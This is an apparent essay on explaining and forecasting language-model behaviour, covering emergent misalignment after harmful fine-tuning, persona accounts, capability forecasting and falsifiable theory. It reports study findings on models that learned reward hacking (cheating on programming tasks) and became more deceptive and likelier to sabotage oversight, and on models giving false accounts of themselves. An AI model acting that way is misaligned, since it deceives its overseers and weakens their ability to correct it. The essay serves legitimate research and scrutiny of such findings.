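An experiment by Wang and colleagues counts against the erosion of safety training as the main cause. They repeated the fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. Before the fine-tuning, this version had a few specific faults but wasn't broadly harmful. If harmful data only wore away safety training, it should have had little effect on this version, but it made it about as harmful as it made the ordinary one. The results were less clear when the researchers rewarded a reasoning model,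 o3-mini, for bad answers. The version without safety training became substantially more harmful than the ordinary one, so safety training seems to offer some protection against this kind of training.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers whether harmful fine-tuning instead damages the model's ability to keep characters apart. It proposes an experiment that could distinguish this damage from a shift towards a harmful character. Researchers would fine-tune a model on harmful data while also training it to keep answering questionnaires as many different characters, as it did before. If the Assistant still became harmful while the other characters stayed distinct, this damage couldn't be the cause.

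Another rival explanation is that the general solution is easier to learn than the narrow one. "Give bad answers" is a simpler rule than "give bad answers about medicine and good ones about everything else". Wang and colleagues' experiment with o3-mini lends this some support, because a reward is a single number, which contains far less information than a written answer, yet it was enough to produce broad misalignment. They conclude that such behaviour is "easy to specify", and suggest that this may be because the model already represents a character who behaves that way. The simplicity and character explanations conflict only if the general solution would be just as easy to learn without such a character.

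Researchers can separate them by blocking the model's representation of the character during fine-tuning and checking whether the model still becomes broadly harmful. Nadaf did this with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. To find the representation, Nadaf had the model read the same response after two different instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. Since the response was identical, any difference in its activations had to come from how the instructions described the speaker. The differences overlapped strongly across four unrelated subjects.

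When Nadaf removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, the share of harmful answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding the character's directions to a model that had no harmful training produced harmful answers up to 45.4% of the time. The character account implies these results. However, blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the model may have shown no broad misalignment because it had learned nothing from the harmful data. A better test would leave the narrow learning intact.

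Another of Nadaf's tests avoids that problem. It compares the character account with the idea that the spread is a by-product, because some of the changes that help with the narrow task also affect other behaviour. The number of bad examples stays the same, but they cover four subjects instead of one. Bad advice in four fields is stronger evidence of a bad character, so the character account implies more harm on unrelated questions. If the spread were a by-product, the effect should be no greater than that of the four separate changes added together. Nadaf found a greater effect, even after allowing for the greater variety of subjects.

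Other results from the same study fit the character account badly. In the judged answers, the control that had made the original finding so striking didn't show the expected difference. Models trained on insecure code gave harmful answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and models trained on the same code for educational purposes did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. These rates are low and come from one fairly small model, so they don't refute Betley's result, but they are a reason to repeat the control on more models. Nadaf also calculated how the first training step would change the model's preference for harmful answers. Insecure code would raise it slightly more than the educational version, as the account implies, but ordinary harmless chat would raise it more than either, and Nadaf doesn't know why.

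### Whether a character can be fitted to any behaviour

The most serious objection to explanations by character is that someone can always think of a character that fits what an assistant has just done. They can call it cautious when it refuses and eager to please when it agrees.

Marks and colleagues explain awkward cases in a way that makes the account hard to falsify. Assistants have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and Claude Haiku 4.5 both denied and affirmed within a few lines that 3 + 5 = 8. People rarely do this. Marks and colleagues reply that an author can write a character badly, and that the model was trying to play a competent assistant and failed. They say the same about meaningless strings of text that make a model comply with harmful requests. Each explanation is plausible, but together they mean that strange behaviour never counts against the account as long as the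 model's limited ability might have caused it. To make this defence testable, researchers would first have to show separately what the model can do. An un-humanlike mistake on something the model can demonstrably do would then be evidence against the account.

A defender of this theory can also add characters to explain a model's behavior. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that developers train to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could be playing a well-informed character who lies, or it could switch, for those questions only, to an honest character who knows of nothing after 2020. The answers would be the same, so distinguishing these explanations would require evidence from inside the model.

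Marks and colleagues leave open how much of an assistant's behaviour comes from the character. In one experiment, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's unfinished message, so it was writing the user's words rather than the Assistant's. In the message, the user flips a coin to choose between a harmless maths problem and a request for help with mass poisoning. The model made the coin land on the maths problem 88% of the time and on the harmful request 1% of the time. In variants of the test, the pretrained model typically gave both outcomes about equal chances. The result counts against the view that a post-trained model is still a neutral simulator. But it doesn't show whether the Assistant's preferences leak into other text or the model itself has acquired preferences, because it is consistent with both.

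The best reply to the objection is to measure the character before testing the assistant, because a prediction based on that measurement can be wrong, unlike an explanation based on a character inferred afterwards. Wang and colleagues have taken a first step towards such a test. They mixed good and bad training examples in varying proportions and found that the toxic persona feature was already clearly more active when only 5% of the data were bad, though the model still gave no harmful answers in their tests. Harmful answers appeared when 25% of the data were bad for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored zero on the main test of misalignment, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

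In both cases, the feature revealed something the standard test had missed, but not what form the misconduct would take. None of the behaviour patterns Wang and colleagues recorded in their fine-tuned models matched the pattern that any single feature produced. A stricter test would start with training data that nobody has tried. Researchers would measure which traits the data strengthen, publish a list of the behaviours that should become more common and those that should not, and only then question the model. If they had predicted sarcasm and the model became dishonest instead, they couldn't rescue the prediction by describing a new character.

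## How well behaviour can be predicted, and what a mature theory would have to add

A theory of how language models behave should add to what we can learn from a good record of their past answers. For questions with a right answer, such records already predict performance quite well. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) forecast, without examining a model's activations or training, whether it will get a particular question right.

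### Forecasting single answers

An average score doesn't help much in predicting whether a model will answer a particular question correctly. DeepSeek-R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in a well-known mathematics competition, but a forecast based only on that figure would be the same for the easiest problem and the hardest. Zhou and colleagues instead rate the demands of each question on 18 scales that start at 0. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, five cover fields of knowledge, and the last two cover how unusual the question is and how much work it involves. A question with ten easy additions is harder to get entirely right than a question with one, but only its rating for the amount of work is higher. A nineteenth number records how hard the answer is to guess, which matters for multiple-choice tests.

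The researchers had a language model rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on these scales, and checked its ratings against people's. They then had 15 models answer the questions. For each model, they trained a random forest, which combines many simple decision trees, to predict the probability of success from the 19 numbers.

They judged the forecasts by discrimination and calibration error. Discrimination is the chance that a question the model got right received a higher forecast than one it got wrong, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration error is the average gap between the forecasts and the results. If the forecast for a group of questions was 70% and the model got 68% of them right, the gap is 0.02. For comparison, they also trained a small language model to make forecasts directly from the text of the questions.

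| New to the forecaster | Discrimination, from ratings | Calibration error, from ratings | Discrimination, from text | Calibration error, from text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions only | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.04 |
| Whole tasks | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.79 | 0.08 |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.12 |

The ratings hold up better on unfamiliar material, and the forest took 4 seconds to train, compared with 300 hours for the language model.

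Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of this work, claims about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B do on new tasks. That figure appears to be the forecasts' discrimination on new questions from familiar tasks, which was 0.88 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for Llama. On new tasks, it was 0.85 and 0.84. Discrimination measures how well the forecasts separate questions a model gets right from those it gets wrong, which differs from the share of forecasts that come true. GPT-4o got 71% of the questions right, so always forecasting success would have been 71% accurate.

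Zhou and colleagues say that their method both predicts and explains failures. If a question demands level 4 of some ability and the model has only level 2, they attribute the failure to that gap. Such an explanation can be useful, and it can turn out to be false. But they define a model's ability as the level at which it succeeds half the time, so the score summarises the model's answers. A developer can't learn from it why the model is at level 2 or what training would bring it to level 4.

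The method also can't predict anything about a model until that model has answered a large set of rated questions. The strongest model in the study was OpenAI's o1, and few questions were at the highest levels. The ADeLe Team acknowledges that much more powerful models have come out since.

### Extrapolating a trend

We can forecast what future models will be able to do by extending a trend. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation organisation METR, introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Researchers estimate it by timing experts on a range of tasks, recording which tasks the model completes, and fitting a curve that relates its chance of success to the experts' time. For o3 the horizon was about 110 minutes. The horizon of leading models had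 doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024.

The forecast depends heavily on the doubling time. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it would grow from 110 minutes to 440, or about a working day, in fourteen months. If it doubles every four months, it would reach about 21 hours in the same period. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so properly checking the faster forecast would require new ones.

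The measurements are also uncertain. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for errors in the human times might lower the horizons of leading models by about 30%, but couldn't rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%. In January, METR (2026) had reported that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and research tasks, which would reduce a horizon of 110 minutes to between one and three minutes. The trend is therefore useful for forecasting one type of work, but it doesn't explain why the doubling should continue.

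Expert judgement is another baseline. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2026 that experts had expected a score of 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, whereas GPT-5.2 scored 33%. This was a large error, but on only one set of problems.

### What a theory would have to add

Simon and colleagues list seven properties they want a theory of training to have. A mature theory of what trained models do would have to meet further requirements, and existing work already shows what passing or failing them would look like.

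The theory's predictions should be public before the test, with error bars, and should cover tasks and models that nobody has tried. McCoy and colleagues' claim that models do better on probable answers passes on timing, because they made it before Claude 3 and Llama 3 came out. It fails on precision, because they predicted only the direction of the effect. The size of the test matters too. If a theory predicts failure on a proportion p of prompts and researchers try n of them, chance alone produces a 95% margin of about

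1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If a theory predicts a failure rate of 20%, the 95% margin of sampling error is about 11 percentage points with 50 prompts and 2.5 with 1,000. An observed rate of 30% would therefore be compatible with the theory in a test of 50 prompts but would refute it in a test of 1,000.

A theory should also improve on the statistical forecast. The claim that models make more mistakes on longer problems wouldn't do this, since the ratings already include the amount of work. The claim that models do better when the correct answer is a probable sentence might. GPT-4 decoded 51% of probable sentences in rot-13 and 13% of improbable ones. If both kinds received the same ratings and were equally common, the forest's best forecast would be 32% for each, with an average squared error of 0.218. A theory that predicted both rates in advance would lower this error to 0.182. But the scale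 for unusual questions may already capture some of the difference, so researchers would have to rate the sentences to find out.

Correct predictions about changes in training would be stronger evidence, because they can't be made from a record of past answers. The rules for scaling a network's settings pass this test for width, since they correctly predicted how to adjust the learning rate in a wider network. METR's trend can't be used to predict what would happen if a developer removed half the program code from the training text. The character account makes predictions about such changes, but one failed in Nadaf's calculation, where ordinary chat raised a model's preference for harmful answers more than insecure code did.

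We should also be able to tell before a test whether the theory applies. The formula for the highest stable sharpness meets this requirement because it covers training that uses the full data set at every step, which anyone can check. Gurnee and colleagues can't yet classify an arbitrary task in advance, so their claim about which tasks need the J-space doesn't meet it.

Finally, a theory should still hold when training methods change. The effect of probable answers persisted in o1, but Chollet's forecast about ARC failed once reasoning models arrived. On new benchmarks, the statistical method's discrimination fell more for o1 (from 0.85 to 0.71) than for GPT-4o (from 0.88 to 0.83).

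### Who "we" are and who had the idea

Feldstein describes two failures that would be good targets for such a theory. In the first, a user asks an assistant why humans find it hard to think about AI, using "we" to mean humans, and the assistant wrongly includes itself. A harder version starts with "ChatGPT, we need to talk", so the meaning of "we" changes partway through. In the second, an assistant credits its own ideas to the user during a long collaboration.

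In March, Feldstein guaranteed that readers could get any leading model to make a mistake with "we" within a couple of tries, and wrote that models weren't improving much at such tasks. By May, he thought they were getting better, though he could still cause pronoun errors fairly easily (*Claude Interviews Me About How AI Works*, Feldstein, 2026). He doesn't report how many times he tried. A model that errs on 10% of such prompts has a 19% chance of at least one error in two tries and a 65% chance in ten. Because a determined user will soon find an error even at that rate, a theory has to predict how often errors occur.

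One possible cause of the error with "we" is that English doesn't mark whether the word includes the listener. Another is that people wrote nearly all the training text about "we humans", so a reply in a human voice is probable even when the model has correctly resolved who "we" refers to. Indonesian could help separate these causes because it has different words for "we" including the listener ("kita") and "we" excluding the listener ("kami"). Using "kami" for humans in the question should remove most of the errors if ambiguity causes them, but leave many if the human voice of the training text does.

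For misplaced credit, a theory in the style of McCoy and colleagues could start from a bias towards the user. Suppose a model favours the user as the source of any idea by 6 to 1 before it takes the conversation into account. Suppose also that the evidence for the true source gets weaker as the conversation gets longer. Multiplying the odds gives these invented results:

| Evidence for the true source | User's ideas credited to the user | Assistant's ideas credited to the user |
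|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1 | 99.8% | 6% |
| 4 to 1 | 96% | 60% |
| None | 86% | 86% |

If the model merely forgot, without any bias, it would attribute both kinds of idea to the wrong person equally often. Researchers can compare these accounts by writing pairs of conversations that differ only in who proposes the idea. They would have to estimate the bias and the rate of fading from short conversations, publish a forecast for much longer ones, and then run them. The theory would pass if the errors stayed within its stated margins and it correctly forecast how far they would fall after training on messages that each name their author. It would fail if the errors were equal in both directions and its defenders then decided that this model had no bias.

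The statistical baseline for such failures is weak. Only around 300 of Zhou and colleagues' questions tested reasoning about other minds, and few involved interaction. A theory could therefore add a lot here, but researchers would have to build a better baseline to show that it did.

### Feldstein's own theory

Feldstein's paper "Distinctions Worth Preserving" sets out a theory he calls the conservation of predictive meaning, which holds that training keeps the distinctions that help prediction and discards the rest. He published the code and data from his test. He says he wants to persuade researchers to demand theories that could be wrong, and that the paper will have succeeded if this leads someone to refute it.

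In the May interview, Claude Opus 4.7 gives much of the exposition, and Feldstein accepts its main points. One of them is mistaken. Claude says Gold's proof doesn't apply to language models because they accumulate distinctions instead of choosing among grammars, but Gold's theorem covers every possible learner, whatever its method. The proof doesn't apply because language models have an easier task than the one Gold considered.

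Feldstein also gives a central role to softmax, the formula that turns scores into probabilities:

p(option i) = e^(score i) / Σ e^(score j)

He connects it with a rule that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed for human choices in the 1950s, under which adding an option doesn't change the ratio between the probabilities of the others. Two options with scores of 2 and 1 get probabilities of 73% and 27%. Adding a third option with a score of 1 reduces these to 58% and 21%, but the first is still 2.7 times as probable as the second. The mathematics is right, but an untrained network with random weights has the same property, so the property can't explain which distinctions training preserves. The ratio also stays fixed only while the scores do, and a language model calculates new scores at every token.

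In the interview, Feldstein proposes another test for Karvonen's chess model. Researchers would insert an impossible move into a game and compare the model's next predictions with those after a corresponding legal move. If the model continues as though the impossible move were merely improbable, Feldstein says, the theory is probably wrong.

He would need to say how large a disturbance he expects. A positive result would also do little to favour his theory, because any account on which the model tracks the board implies some confusion. A better test would check whether a model discards the information the theory says it does. In the taxi model trained on random walks, the starting point of a ride doesn't help predict the next turn once the current position and the destination are known. The theory therefore implies that a probe would recover the starting point no better from the trained network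 than from an untrained one. If the probe did clearly better on the trained network, that result would count against the theory, while many rival accounts allow it.

### Obstacles to a fair test

Outsiders often can't run a fair test of a theory on leading models. Mossel (2026) discusses the reasons in *The Refutability Gap*, though he is writing about a different kind of claim, that language models reason like people or make scientific discoveries. He argues that many such claims aren't properly scientific because nobody outside the company that built the model has what they would need to refute them.

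Companies don't publish their training data or offer tools to search it. Even with access, researchers could miss an answer that appears in another language or in different words. This makes it hard to establish that a task is new. If a theory predicts that a model will fail at new tasks and the model succeeds, its defenders can excuse the failed prediction by suggesting that the answer was in the training text.

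Many companies also keep updating their models, so the original researchers may be unable to repeat their own experiment. Published claims often come without the transcript, which would show how much the human contributed. One transcript may not be enough either, since some assistants carry summaries over from earlier chats. Mossel also objects that researchers seldom report failed attempts. If 20 teams each run a test that a false theory has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one team will have a success to publish.

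Mossel wants the training algorithm, the data with a search tool, the model and the full transcripts to be public. Pythia and some other research models come close to this, but a theory tested only on them may not apply to leading products. Researchers can do some of the testing without the companies' help by writing new tasks after a model's release, publishing a dated forecast and reporting every attempt. Others could repeat these tests only if the company kept the exact version of the model available. These tests would not show how a change in the training data affects a leading model, which only its developer can test at present.

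### Whether such a theory is possible or needed

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that language models are complex systems, like the weather or the brain. They doubt that anyone can describe how such a huge network works briefly enough for a person to understand. They recommend studying its large-scale patterns first, so they object to explaining models circuit by circuit, not to theory in general.

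Simon and colleagues agree that the obstacle is "not *opacity*, but *complexity*". They reply that a theory should leave out most of the detail, because a map at full resolution would be as big as the world. This is a good reply for quantities such as the loss, but nobody yet knows which details a theory of behaviour can safely leave out. A single phrase in the training data, such as one saying that insecure code is for a security course, can change how a model answers unrelated questions.

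In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), Stephen Wolfram trained very simple programs by making random changes and keeping those that helped. The programs learned their tasks, but in ways that followed no recognisable plan. He compares this to building a wall from whatever irregular stones fit, and connects it with computational irreducibility, his term for processes whose outcome nobody can work out faster than by running them. If language models work like this, there may be no general account of how they produce their answers.

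But a process can be irreducible in detail and still have predictable statistics. Wolfram's best-known example, Rule 30, fills a grid of cells row by row, and the colour of each cell depends on three cells in the row above. Nobody has found a shortcut to calculate the colour of the central cell in a distant row, yet about half of the central cells computed so far are black. Simon and colleagues likewise argue that training has regularities beneath its complexity, and the scaling laws support their argument.

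The forecasts from question ratings are evidence that some behaviour is regular too. Nineteen numbers per question couldn't have predicted success so well if a model's successes followed no pattern that people could describe. The forecasts still leave many errors unexplained, and Wolfram may be right about those. Failing to find a shortcut for a particular behaviour doesn't show that none exists, but a theory that predicted the behaviour in advance would refute his claim for that case.

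Others doubt that we need a theory, since engineers have built these systems without one. Simon and colleagues point out that steam engines also came before thermodynamics, which then explained much more than engines. They add that a technology is hard to regulate if nobody can describe it clearly.

AI systems might work out how they function before human researchers do. They may well help, for example by proposing theories and running experiments. But we would still have to test their proposals, and a model's account of itself deserves no special trust. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a false account of how it adds. In Feldstein's interview, Opus mentioned what surprises most readers when it describes his paper to them, but Feldstein noted that it had never described the paper to any readers.
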